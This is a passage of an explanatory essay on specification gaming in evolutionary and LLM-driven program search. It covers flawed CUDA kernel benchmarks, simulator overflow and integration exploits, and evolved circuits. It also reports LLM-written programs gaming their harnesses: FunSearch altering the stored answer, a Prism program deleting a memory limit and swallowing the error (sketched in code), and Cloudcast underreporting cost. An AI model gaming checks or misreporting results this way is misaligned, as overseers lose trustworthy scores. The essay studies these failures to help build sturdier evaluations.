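Sakana's researchers published a follow-up in September 2025 that dealt with flaws in the tasks themselves, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues). A new version of their system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they excluded the almost 90 tasks they judged to be flawed, the average fell to 1.49. If both figures are simple averages, the excluded tasks averaged about 5.2.

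They excluded tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, were nearly uniform, or barely changed with the input or the random seed. They also used a language model to find tasks whose PyTorch version did unnecessary work.

A harness has to allow for rounding errors, so it can accept wrong answers when the correct outputs are small. For example, softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 1,000 numbers the average share is 0.001, so a harness that tolerated errors of 0.01 would usually accept a kernel that returned only zeros.

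The researchers give two examples of "cheating" kernels, with speed-ups of 51 and 124 times. The first multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch version did a full matrix multiplication, while the kernel multiplied each row by one number. The kernel did solve the task, so it wasn't an exploit in the sense of gaining a score without doing the work. But the speed-up was misleading, because any competent programmer would have made the PyTorch version multiply each row by one number too.

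The second task applied softmax to a single value. The result is always e^x / e^x = 1, so the kernel used the constant 1 and ignored the convolution that was supposed to come first. That answer is also correct for every input of that shape. The fault was in the task, whose result didn't depend on its main computation.

The new benchmark, robust-kbench, has tasks from real neural networks, including an image classifier and parts of the Llama language model. A kernel has to give the right results for several input sizes, initial weights and random seeds, with a tolerance of 0.00001. One task uses batches of 64 and 4, and layers with 10 or 4,096 outputs.

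A kernel that passes these checks is correct at several sizes but may not be fast at all of them. Lange and colleagues measured speed at only one size during the search. When they tried other sizes, two of the simpler kernels lost much of their advantage, while a more complex one from an image-recognition network kept it.

### Timing a GPU kernel

The choice of comparison also matters. PyTorch can run an operation directly or compile it first, and the same kernel can look very different against the two versions. These are some of the September results on an H100:

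| Kernel | Speed-up over ordinary PyTorch | Speed-up over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 12.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama RMSNorm | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 2.59 |
| MNIST cross-entropy | 0.91 | 24.87 |

A figure below 1 means the kernel was slower. Elsewhere the paper describes its LayerNorm speed-up as being over compiled PyTorch, which contradicts the table, so the two LayerNorm figures may be swapped. Either way, the kernel was more than 12 times as fast as one version and less than a fifth as fast as the other.

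Small kernels are also hard to time because the computer's main processor, the CPU, has to prepare and launch the work. If o is this overhead and g the time on the GPU, the measured speed-up from an old kernel to a new one is

(o_old + g_old) / (o_new + g_new)

Suppose the overhead is 10 microseconds and the GPU work takes 2. Halving the GPU time gives a measured speed-up of 12/11, or about 1.09. A kernel that leaves the GPU work unchanged but skips 6 microseconds of preparation gets 12/6, or 2. The search would select the second kernel, although the first would be much faster on a large input, where GPU work takes most of the time.

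Robust-kbench runs each kernel 25 times to warm up and then averages 2,000 timed runs. The averaging reduces random error about 45-fold but doesn't remove the overhead, which is part of every run. The researchers also tried several timing methods. The overall pattern of the kernels' performance held across them, but the sizes of the speed-ups varied.

A GPU also works asynchronously, so the CPU hands over a job and carries on without waiting for the result. A harness must wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock, or it will time only the handover. But a kernel can put its work in a separate queue, called a stream, and a harness that waits only for the default stream will stop the clock too early.

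The start-up Wafer looked for hidden streams by running each kernel several times and comparing the timings, but it discarded the outputs. A faulty kernel that requested more of the GPU's fast shared memory than the limit allows passed these checks. Wafer's engineers noticed only because the speed looked wrong. The kernel passed again when they retested it on the same version of AMD's GPU software, but crashed on a newer version that enforced the limit. Wafer then added a check that a kernel's outputs agree from run to run.

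That check would catch a kernel that returns random data left in memory, but not one that returns a leftover copy of the reference answer, because that answer is the same every time.

### Running a candidate on a clean machine

The intended score depends only on the candidate program p. If candidates share files or memory with the harness, the score also depends on m, the state left behind by earlier programs, and running p can change m for the next candidate. Rerunning a high-scoring candidate alone on a clean copy of the machine shows how much of its score came from m.

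| Candidate | What it relied on | Result on a clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| The program that deleted the target files | The target files being within reach | Still perfect, because it deletes them again |
| Its peers | The files being gone | Fall to their real scores |
| A kernel that does nothing | The reference answer left in memory | Passes if the harness runs the reference first |
| H59 | Other heuristics' conjectures | Has nothing to sign |
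| The sorting program that returns an empty list | A weak test | Still passes |

A clean copy therefore exposes candidates that depend on other candidates, but not those that set up the exploit again in each run. The order of steps within a run matters for those. If the harness reads the target files into its own memory before it starts the candidate, the candidate can't change the comparison by deleting them. For a GPU kernel, the harness should instead run the candidate first and compute the reference answer afterwards. It also needs a new input for each test, since the answer from the previous test may still be in memory.

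## Exploiting arithmetic errors, simulator shortcuts and chip physics

Running a candidate on a clean machine doesn't help when the flaw is in the score calculation, because the same code makes the same error on every machine. Many harnesses calculate scores with a physics simulator, and evolved programs and creatures have exploited simulators' rounding, time steps and number formats. A sandbox would not have stopped them, because they used the intended interface, returning numbers or body designs that the simulator handled badly.

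Researchers can avoid simulators by evolving circuits on real chips, but these circuits can come to rely on anything physical in the laboratory, including its temperature and nearby computers.

### Landing an aircraft with an impossible force

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, evolved programs to stop landing aircraft. Each aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program controls the drums' brakes.

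*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a task in which a program had to brake aircraft weighing 4,000 to 25,000 kg and landing at 30 to 100 metres per second. After every 10 metres of cable, the program received the length of cable rolled out and the speed of the drum, and returned the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. Each aircraft had to stop within 335 metres, with no more than 360 kilonewtons (kN) of force on the cable and 2.8 g on the pilot. The force on the aircraft itself was also limited. A simulator calculated each landing in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, and the harness added penalties for broken requirements, so a program that met every requirement scored zero.

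Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. In their account, the programs produced forces too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded almost no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

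An unsigned 16-bit integer holds values from 0 to 65,535. The next number, 65,536, takes 17 binary digits, a 1 followed by sixteen 0s. The first digit doesn't fit, so the number rolls over and the computer stores 0. For any larger number, it stores the remainder after division by 65,536. Suppose a simulator stored the force on the cable this way, in units of 10 newtons, so that the limit of 360 kN became 36,000.

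| True force | In units of 10 newtons | Stored value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 kN | 35,000 | 35,000 | Within the limit |
| 400 kN | 40,000 | 40,000 | Too strong |
| 655.36 kN | 65,536 | 0 | Within the limit, with no stress at all |
| 1,000 kN | 100,000 | 34,464 | Within the limit |
| 1,100 kN | 110,000 | 44,464 | Too strong |

Any force from 655.36 kN to 1,015.36 kN would pass, and so would about 55 percent of all larger forces, so a random program that brakes far too hard would have a good chance of passing.

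Feldt had given a different account in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002). He wrote that, at a particular point in the simulation, the programs returned "not-a-number" (NaN), the value a computer uses for the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. He didn't mention a force that rolled over to zero.

The earlier account fits the experiment better. Feldt's programs could calculate with floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits and an exponent. In the standard format, a result that is too large becomes infinity instead of rolling over, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. Any test of whether NaN is greater than another number comes out false, so a harness like this one would fail:

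```
while speed > 0:
    simulate the next step
if force > 360:
    add a penalty
```

If the speed becomes NaN, the loop ends as if the aircraft had stopped. If the force becomes NaN, the harness adds no penalty. The two accounts may describe the same bug, because Feldt's simulator was written in Java, which turns NaN into 0 when converting it to an integer.

Feldt wrote that the whole population soon used the exploit, and that he easily spotted the fault by tracing one simulated landing. He fixed it, checked the simulator for similar faults and started again. The task was then as hard as he had expected. He ran the system 80 times, evolving 1,000 programs for 200 generations each time, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. The best of these 80 failed 392 landings, and the average was about 1,300.

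In the 1998 paper, Feldt called the evaluation environment a "single point of failure" because it judges every program. He also saw a use for what had happened, and in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999) he proposed evolving programs early in a project to learn which requirements are hard to meet. The 2002 report proposed a tool that searches for tests that reveal unfamiliar behaviour in a developer's software.

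### Free energy from crude integration

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks that controlled the joints. The creatures could walk, swim and jump. Lehman and colleagues describe how some early swimmers exploited the simulation by twitching small parts of their bodies very quickly, which gave them "free energy" and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

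The energy came from the way the simulator calculated motion in short time steps rather than continuously. Sims first used the explicit Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. This is accurate if they change little in that time.

The simplest example is an object on a spring, swinging back and forth with no friction. Let x be its distance from the centre, v its speed and w its angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. The spring accelerates the object by −w²x. With a time step of h, the Euler method calculates

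x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hw²x

For each kilogram, the object's energy is E = ½(v² + w²x²), which should never change. After one step it is

E_new = ½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²]

When the squares are multiplied out, the terms −2hw²xv and +2hw²xv cancel, which leaves

E_new = E · (1 + (hw)²)

The energy grows at every step, wherever the object is in its swing.

| hw | Energy after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After one full swing |
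|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0001 times | 1.001 times | 1.01 times | 1.06 times |
| 0.1 | 1.01 times | 1.1 times | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.25 times | 9.3 times | 4.9 billion times | 16.5 times |

Over a period T, the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(hw²T) when hw is small. Because w is squared, fast movements gain far more energy than slow ones. With a step of h = 0.01 seconds, an object's energy grows by a factor of about 12 in 10 seconds if w = 5, and about 21,000 if w = 10.

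This also explains why small body parts worked best. Halving a block's length, width and height reduces its mass to 1/8 and its moment of inertia (its resistance to turning) to 1/32. On a joint with the same stiffness, the smaller block swings about 5.7 (√32) times as fast. If hw is 0.1 for the larger block, it is 0.57 for the smaller one, and the gain per step rises from 1 percent to 32 percent.

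Water resists movement and drains energy. If it slows the object by cv, where c measures the resistance, the energy changes on average by a factor of

1 − hc + (hw)²

per step. It grows only if hw² is greater than c. Slow strokes therefore lose energy, as they should, and only fast ones gain it. That matches the account by Lehman and colleagues, in which the method worked well for typical motion. Neural networks controlled the joints of Sims's creatures, so a spring is only a rough model of them. It shows where the energy came from but not how much the creatures gained.

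Shorter time steps reduce the problem slowly, since halving h halves the exponent hw²T but doubles the computing time. A common alternative is to calculate the new speed first and use it to update the position, so that x_new = x + h · v_new. The energy then fluctuates slightly but doesn't build up, provided hw is less than 2. Lehman and colleagues don't say which repair Sims chose.

Sims also found a bug in the collision code. When he evolved creatures to jump, some triggered it by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together, which threw them into the air. After he fixed the bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

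### Bodies that changed the time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues (2013) ran into a related problem when they evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted its time step to each creature, using smaller steps for creatures with more cells because it estimated that they were less stable.

Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures evolved bodies with only a few cells, which led the simulator to use a long time step. The creatures' lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upwards. These pushes made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

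The arithmetic is similar to the spring's. Suppose the ground pushes back like a stiff spring, with a force of k newtons per metre of depth, and a cell of mass m reaches the surface at speed v. In the next step it sinks to a depth of vh without slowing down, because the simulator calculated the step as if nothing were in the way. It still has its kinetic energy, ½mv², but the compressed ground now stores another ½k(vh)². The total is

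½mv² · (1 + kh²/m)

With w² = k/m, the energy is again multiplied by 1 + (hw)², so tripling the time step h makes the extra energy nine times as large. If a large creature gained 1 percent at each bounce, a small one with three times the step would gain 9 percent.

Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground to absorb the extra energy, raised the minimum size of a creature, and adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce sinking. Using the same short step for every creature would also have worked, but it would have required the extra computation that the variable step was meant to avoid.

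Simulators can also fail when a candidate creates conditions their makers did not anticipate. William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They scored each arrangement with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next results violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

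### A circuit with disconnected parts

Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex wanted evolved circuits to use the physics of the chip. He tested every candidate on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that distinguishes between two tones, square waves at 1 and 10 kilohertz (kHz). It was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

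He used a corner of the chip with 10 by 10 cells. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, so even a chain of all 100 cells delays it by at most half a microsecond, while the faster tone repeats only every 100 microseconds.

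Thompson's harness avoided several of the leaks that other experiments had. It reset the chip before each test, so that nothing remained from the previous candidate. It also played five bursts of each tone in a new random order each time. A device called an integrator added up the output voltage during each half-second burst, and the score was

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ i₁ − k₂ Σ i₁₀ |

where i₁ and i₁₀ are the integrator's readings for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The constants k₁ and k₂ are there because the integrator was slightly sensitive to frequency. A circuit that only connected the input to the output gave readings about 0.7 percent higher for the slower tone. With equal constants, this error earned such useless circuits a score, and the search could not get past them. Thompson chose the constants so that a plain connection scored zero.

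The population had 50 members, and each test took five seconds. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts, and its score came from noise. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input. The desired behaviour appeared around generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

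To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 working cells. Some of them had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet fixing the output of one of these severely disrupted the circuit. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one part of a chip disturbs another.

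How the circuit measured time is less clear. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, cite later work that traced the timing to a subtle analogue effect that changed the circuit's internal delays according to the input frequency. The effect was possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store small amounts of charge.

Those delays depend on temperature. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which the population had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C, the output for the fast tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for the slow tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts.

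Thompson also loaded the final population into a different part of the chip. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score there, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population reached a perfect score again. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited the peculiarities of one particular chip. This somewhat overstates Thompson's results, since he moved the circuit only within a single chip and it tolerated a 10-degree range.

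### An oscillator that was really a radio

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe a similar experiment with transistors. Layzell had built a board on which software could connect components through a grid of electronic switches. He put ten transistors on it and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly alternating voltage by itself. Conventional oscillators use a capacitor to set the frequency, but the evolved ones had to work without one.

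A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to start from. Bird and Layzell therefore report a score that also rewarded a strong output of any kind:

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency and k a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max is the lowest frequency in 20 samples divided by the highest, so it is 1 when the frequency is steady. Below 60 hertz the score was just a, which kept the harness from counting 50-hertz mains hum as oscillation.

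Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with circuits that came within 1 percent of the target frequency and produced at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope (an instrument that displays voltages over time) showed that they produced only 10 to 50 millivolts, at a rapidly changing frequency. They were picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

The harness took 20 samples of each circuit, 100 microseconds apart, so each test covered only 2 milliseconds. The signals were steady enough over that time to score well. The mains rule had excluded one source of stray signals, but nobody had considered that the computers could be another.

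A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. These circuits used the copper tracks on the board as the aerial, and the tracks led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near and fell when that person was earthed.

The successful oscillators also had odd dependencies. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron. After the software set up such a circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if the software set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell think these circuits depended on an initial condition, such as electric charge, that only the original order produced.

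In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. They had been using the instrument as a path to 0 volts. He confirmed this in a simulation, where such a circuit worked after he added a resistance to represent the oscilloscope.

### Whether the evolved circuits count as exploits

The evolved circuits fit the definition of an exploit to different degrees.

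| Circuit | What it relied on | Did it do its task? |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone circuit | Disconnected cells and a 10 °C range of temperatures | Yes |
| Oscillator that stopped with the soldering iron | The order in which the software set the switches | Yes, after the right start |
| Circuits that needed the oscilloscope | A path to 0 volts through the instrument | Only while connected to it |
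| Radio | Signals from nearby computers | No |

Thompson's circuit is the furthest from an exploit. His test measured the intended behavior, and the circuit did distinguish between the tones. Lehman and colleagues count it as a valid solution and compare it with the multiplexer program that relied on the order of its rules. Thompson also wanted evolution to use the silicon freely, so the circuit's reliance on disconnected cells was closer to a success than a loophole.

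One objection to Thompson's test is that it covered only one place on one chip, while a circuit for telling tones apart should work on any chip of the same type and in any ordinary room. Every circuit has limits, and manufacturers sell chips with a stated temperature range. But a designer chooses that range and builds in a margin, while Thompson learned his circuit's range only by heating and cooling it.

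He regarded this as an engineering problem and proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, reports that Thompson and Layzell later varied the conditions during evolution and produced circuits that tolerated changes in temperature. The first circuit therefore had a narrow range because it was tested under narrow conditions, rather than because of a limit in the method.

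The radio is an exploit that scored well because the formula rewarded a strong output and the harness couldn't detect whether the circuit had generated the signal. Its output also fell short of the 100 millivolts that the researchers required of a working oscillator. Bird and Layzell were more interested in the fact that evolution had produced a radio. They argue that a simulation could not have done so, because a programmer must decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect a circuit, and nobody would have included the radio waves from a nearby computer.

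The circuits that needed the oscilloscope are the hardest to classify. Layzell connected it to measure them, and it became one of their components. They worked whenever it was connected, so no measurement with that oscilloscope could have shown that they would fail without it.

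## Why selection finds exploits, and what changes when a language model writes the mutations

Evolved candidates have exploited flaws ranging from rounding errors to an open switch on a circuit board, but two features of evolutionary search explain most cases. The algorithm tries so many candidates that it finds rare behaviours. It then copies the best scorers, so a rare behaviour that raises the score soon becomes common.

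### Finding a rare exploit

Suppose each new candidate has a probability p of containing a particular exploit. After N candidates, the probability that at least one has contained it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

If each candidate independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting the evaluation, a search that evaluates a million candidates has about a 63 percent (1 − 1/e) chance of finding at least one exploit.

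| Candidates evaluated | Chance of finding a one-in-a-million exploit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 250,000 | 22% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 16 million | Over 99.99% |

Someone who tries 100 programs by hand will almost certainly never see this exploit. Thompson's tone experiment evaluated about 250,000 circuits, and Feldt's 80 runs on the aircraft task evaluated 16 million programs.

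The formula assumes that p is constant, but p changes as a population evolves. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a new candidate. If only the complete exploit raises the score, both changes usually have to appear in the same candidate, which happens about once in a million. If the first change raises the score a little by itself, selection spreads it until most new candidates need only the second. The exploit then takes roughly ten thousand candidates instead of a million, including those produced while the first change spreads.

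### Taking over the population

Suppose the algorithm fills each place in the next generation with the winner of a two-way tournament, and a share x of the population has a top-scoring exploit. The winner lacks the exploit only if both candidates lack it, which has probability (1 − x)². The share after one generation is therefore 1 − (1 − x)², and after t generations it is

1 − (1 − x)^(2^t)

For one carrier in a population of 1,000, x is 0.001.

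| Generation | Share of the population with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 12 | 98% |
| 13 | 99.97% |

The researchers David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb gave a general formula for this takeover time. For tournaments of s candidates in a population of n, it is

t = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

With n = 1,000 and s = 2, this gives 8.84 / 0.69, or about 13 generations, and with tournaments of seven, about five. Thirteen generations of 1,000 candidates take 13,000 evaluations, while finding a one-in-a-million exploit takes about a million. To someone watching the scores, the exploit seems to appear all at once, as the perfect scores in GenProg did.

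These figures are averages, and a single carrier can disappear by chance. It enters two tournaments per generation on average, but it has a 13.5 percent chance of entering none, and its line has about a 20 percent chance of dying out within a few generations. Many algorithms remove this risk by copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation.

The formula also ignores mutation, which can break an exploit during copying. If a fraction m of the copies break, the number of carriers is multiplied by 2(1 − m) each generation while they are rare, so the exploit spreads only if m is below one half. Mutation therefore favours behaviours with few parts. If each part has a 2 percent chance of damage in each copy, a solution with 50 essential parts survives intact in 36 percent of copies (0.98⁵⁰), and its carriers decline by 27 percent per generation. An exploit with five parts survives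 in 90 percent of copies, and its carriers increase by 81 percent.

### When the loophole is easier to reach

Exploits often have fewer parts than solutions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories from AI research, includes an example from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one unit and had to learn to work with its teammates to defeat another army. The rewards rose as hoped, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control. This handed their units over to the game's built-in AI, which was good at fighting. To win properly, every agent would have had to learn precise commands and coordinate with the others, whereas the exploit only required leaving the area.

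Those agents learned by reinforcement learning, but an evolutionary algorithm that scored the same battles would have had the same easy path.

Exploits don't always come first, though. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft, where players craft materials into tools. A glitch let the agent make items appear in its inventory without crafting them. It was rewarded for these items but couldn't use them, so it never got as far as making a pickaxe. A version pretrained on only the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably craft the basic items, avoided the trap. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent regularly reaches the later, better-rewarded steps, using the glitch loses more reward than it gains. Whether an exploit wins therefore depends partly on where the search starts and how much reward the real task offers.

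### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Dharna and colleagues apply it to NetHack, a computer game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it would learn nothing, so researchers usually train agents on the game's running score, which counts things like monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 contest, many high-scoring agents stayed in the first few levels and killed monsters over and over.

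An almost perfect measure can still fail this way. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has an exploit that scores 100, and the other candidates' scores reflect their ability exactly, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Candidates | Average best honest score | Chance that at least one has the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.4 | 1% |
| 100 | 75.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 88.5 | Over 99.99% |

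The search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, and the best of 10,000 is nearly certain to be an exploit, even though a researcher who checked ten at random would almost certainly conclude that the score worked. A longer search also finds better legitimate candidates, but it is even more effective at finding the exploit.

### Creativity or oversight

Lehman and colleagues present their cases as evidence that digital evolution is creative, using a common definition of creative as both original and effective. A sceptic could reply that an exploit only shows what the programmer overlooked, because the flaw was already in the test.

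Part of this disagreement is about whether "effective" means scoring well or doing the task. GenProg's program that always returned an empty list passed the tests but was useless for sorting. Every exploit is effective only in the first sense.

If exploits come from carelessness, a careful designer should be able to avoid them. Lehman and colleagues give reason to doubt this, arguing that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. The oscillator experiment supports them, because its designers had already excluded mains hum when the circuits began to pick up signals from nearby computers. GenProg's deleted target files fit the carelessness view better, because a simple check that the files still existed would have prevented the exploit.

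The same process can also find a valid solution that the programmer wrongly assumed was impossible. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments in quantum optics from standard laboratory equipment, at first at random, and reused any useful combinations it found. He allowed it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions (roughly, three matching colours). He assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found an arrangement with 10.

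After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had not known about. Either the first crystal or the second produced all the photons, and quantum mechanics left both possibilities open, which provided the extra dimension. His paper on the idea led to new experiments by several groups.

A bug in Krenn's simulator could have produced the same 10. Krenn could tell from the number that he had overlooked something, but he had to work through the physics to learn whether it was a bug or a discovery.

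### Evolution with a language model

In LLM-driven program evolution, a large language model writes the changed versions of the programs. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, describe the usual loop:

1. The system builds a prompt from the problem statement, the relevant code and some of the best programs so far.
2. The model writes a new program or edits an old one.
3. The harness runs the program on test cases and scores it.
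4. The system stores the program with its score, and picks which stored programs go into the next prompt.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, applied this loop to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The model wrote a function that gave each point a priority, other code built a set from those priorities, and the harness checked the set. The system found new solutions and led to the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound in the problem. Google DeepMind's later AlphaEvolve extended the method to other algorithms and to code for computer hardware. AlphaEvolve is private, but OpenEvolve, the system in the cache-eviction study, is an open-source version of it.

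Unlike random mutation, a language model can use a description of the task and often the surrounding code, which may include the names of the limits and checks that apply. It can also make many changes at once that only work together. Suppose an exploit is a string of ten particular symbols, each chosen from 50 possibilities. Random typing produces it about once in 10¹⁷ tries, but for a language model it may be a single ordinary line of code.

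Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that its programs changed their own inputs or global variables and returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. Others contained guessed names of functions in imported libraries, which random mutation would be unlikely to produce. In one case, FunSearch found where the correct answer was in memory and changed it to make the target easier to reach, which is essentially the same exploit as deleting GenProg's target files. Novikov thinks such exploits are particularly likely when a language model writes code that is then run to evaluate it, but he gave no figures for how often they happened.

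In ordinary evolution, an exploit passes only to descendants. When a language model writes the mutations, an exploit can also spread between unrelated programs, because the prompt for mutating one program can include another high-scoring program, and the model can copy the exploit from there.

### Exploits in computer systems research

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tried the method on ten performance problems in computer systems. They ran OpenEvolve and two similar systems with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, usually for 100 rounds costing less than $30. Many of the results were real improvements, but four of the tasks also produced exploits.

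| Task | What the program had to do | What the exploit did |
|---|---|---|
| EPLB | Spread the parts of a model evenly over GPUs | Gave 97% of the parts zero weight |
| Prism | Place models on GPUs cheaply without exceeding their memory | Deleted the memory limit and ignored the resulting error |
| Cloudcast | Send data to several places in the cloud at the lowest cost | Left out some of the data, which cut costs by 90% |
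| MAS | Improve the way several AI agents work together | Skipped one stage of the evaluation |

EPLB is a task about balancing load in language models made of many "experts", smaller networks, only a few of which process each word. Popular experts need copies on several GPUs so that no GPU becomes a bottleneck. The harness measured balance by dividing the average load on a GPU by the highest load. A program that ignores 97 percent of the experts can score well because it has little load left to balance. The researchers fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. The same task also produced a legitimate program that balanced the load as well as a company's private version and ran 13 times as fast.

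The Prism exploit is harder to spot. Cheng and colleagues don't print the code, but it may have worked like this:

```
try:
    if memory_needed(plan) > GPU_MEMORY_LIMIT:
        plan = make_smaller(plan)
except NameError:
    pass
```

If the model has deleted the line that defines `GPU_MEMORY_LIMIT`, the comparison always causes an error, so the program skips the check and lets any plan through. The code still looks careful because it handles the error instead of crashing.

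That exploit was possible because OpenEvolve let the model rewrite the whole file. Restricting edits to a marked section could have kept the limit out of the model's reach. Cheng and colleagues report that whole-file rewrites made reward hacking (another name for specification gaming) significantly more frequent and more subtle than limited edits did. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the Prism and Cloudcast cases make an increase plausible. The restriction also has to be enforced, because in the cache-eviction study the model edited code that was supposed to be off limits.

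These runs were tiny compared with those of older evolutionary algorithms. If an exploit appears in one in a million candidates, a run of 100 has a 0.01 percent chance of finding it. Exploits turned up on four of ten tasks, so the chance per candidate must have been far higher on those harnesses. If it were one in 100, a run of 100 candidates would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one.

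### An audit of 600 runs

The nearest thing to a count of these exploits comes from IBM. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 600 runs with GPT-5 mini, made up of 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. They mainly wanted to know whether evolution beats asking the model for many independent programs, but a fair comparison also required them to check which of the winning programs worked.

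The largest apparent success was in transaction scheduling, where a program must order 300 database operations so that they finish quickly. One winner scored about five times as high as the best independent programs, but it had scheduled only three of the 300 operations, which the harness accepted. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every operation, the advantage fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times, much as Sakana's large speed-ups shrank once outsiders tested them.

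The exploit also spread as expected from the takeover calculation. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. In three runs the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive, so Oved and colleagues had to leave those runs out.

Three of the five harnesses accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The other two, which used geometry problems, checked the complete answer, and the audit reports no exploits in them.

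On the Cloudcast task, the harness calculated a plan's cost from network data that the program itself submitted, so a program could send all the data and still report a fraction of the true price. An ordinary retest would have missed this exploit because every rerun gave the same low price. Only a comparison with the real network exposed it. Correcting the problem reduced one method's advantage from 1.08 to 1.05, a change too small to raise suspicion from the score alone.

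After these corrections, and with equal spending on both sides, evolution beat independent programs by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one of the geometry problems, evolution won by 23 to 28 percent.

### Fooling a judge that is itself a model

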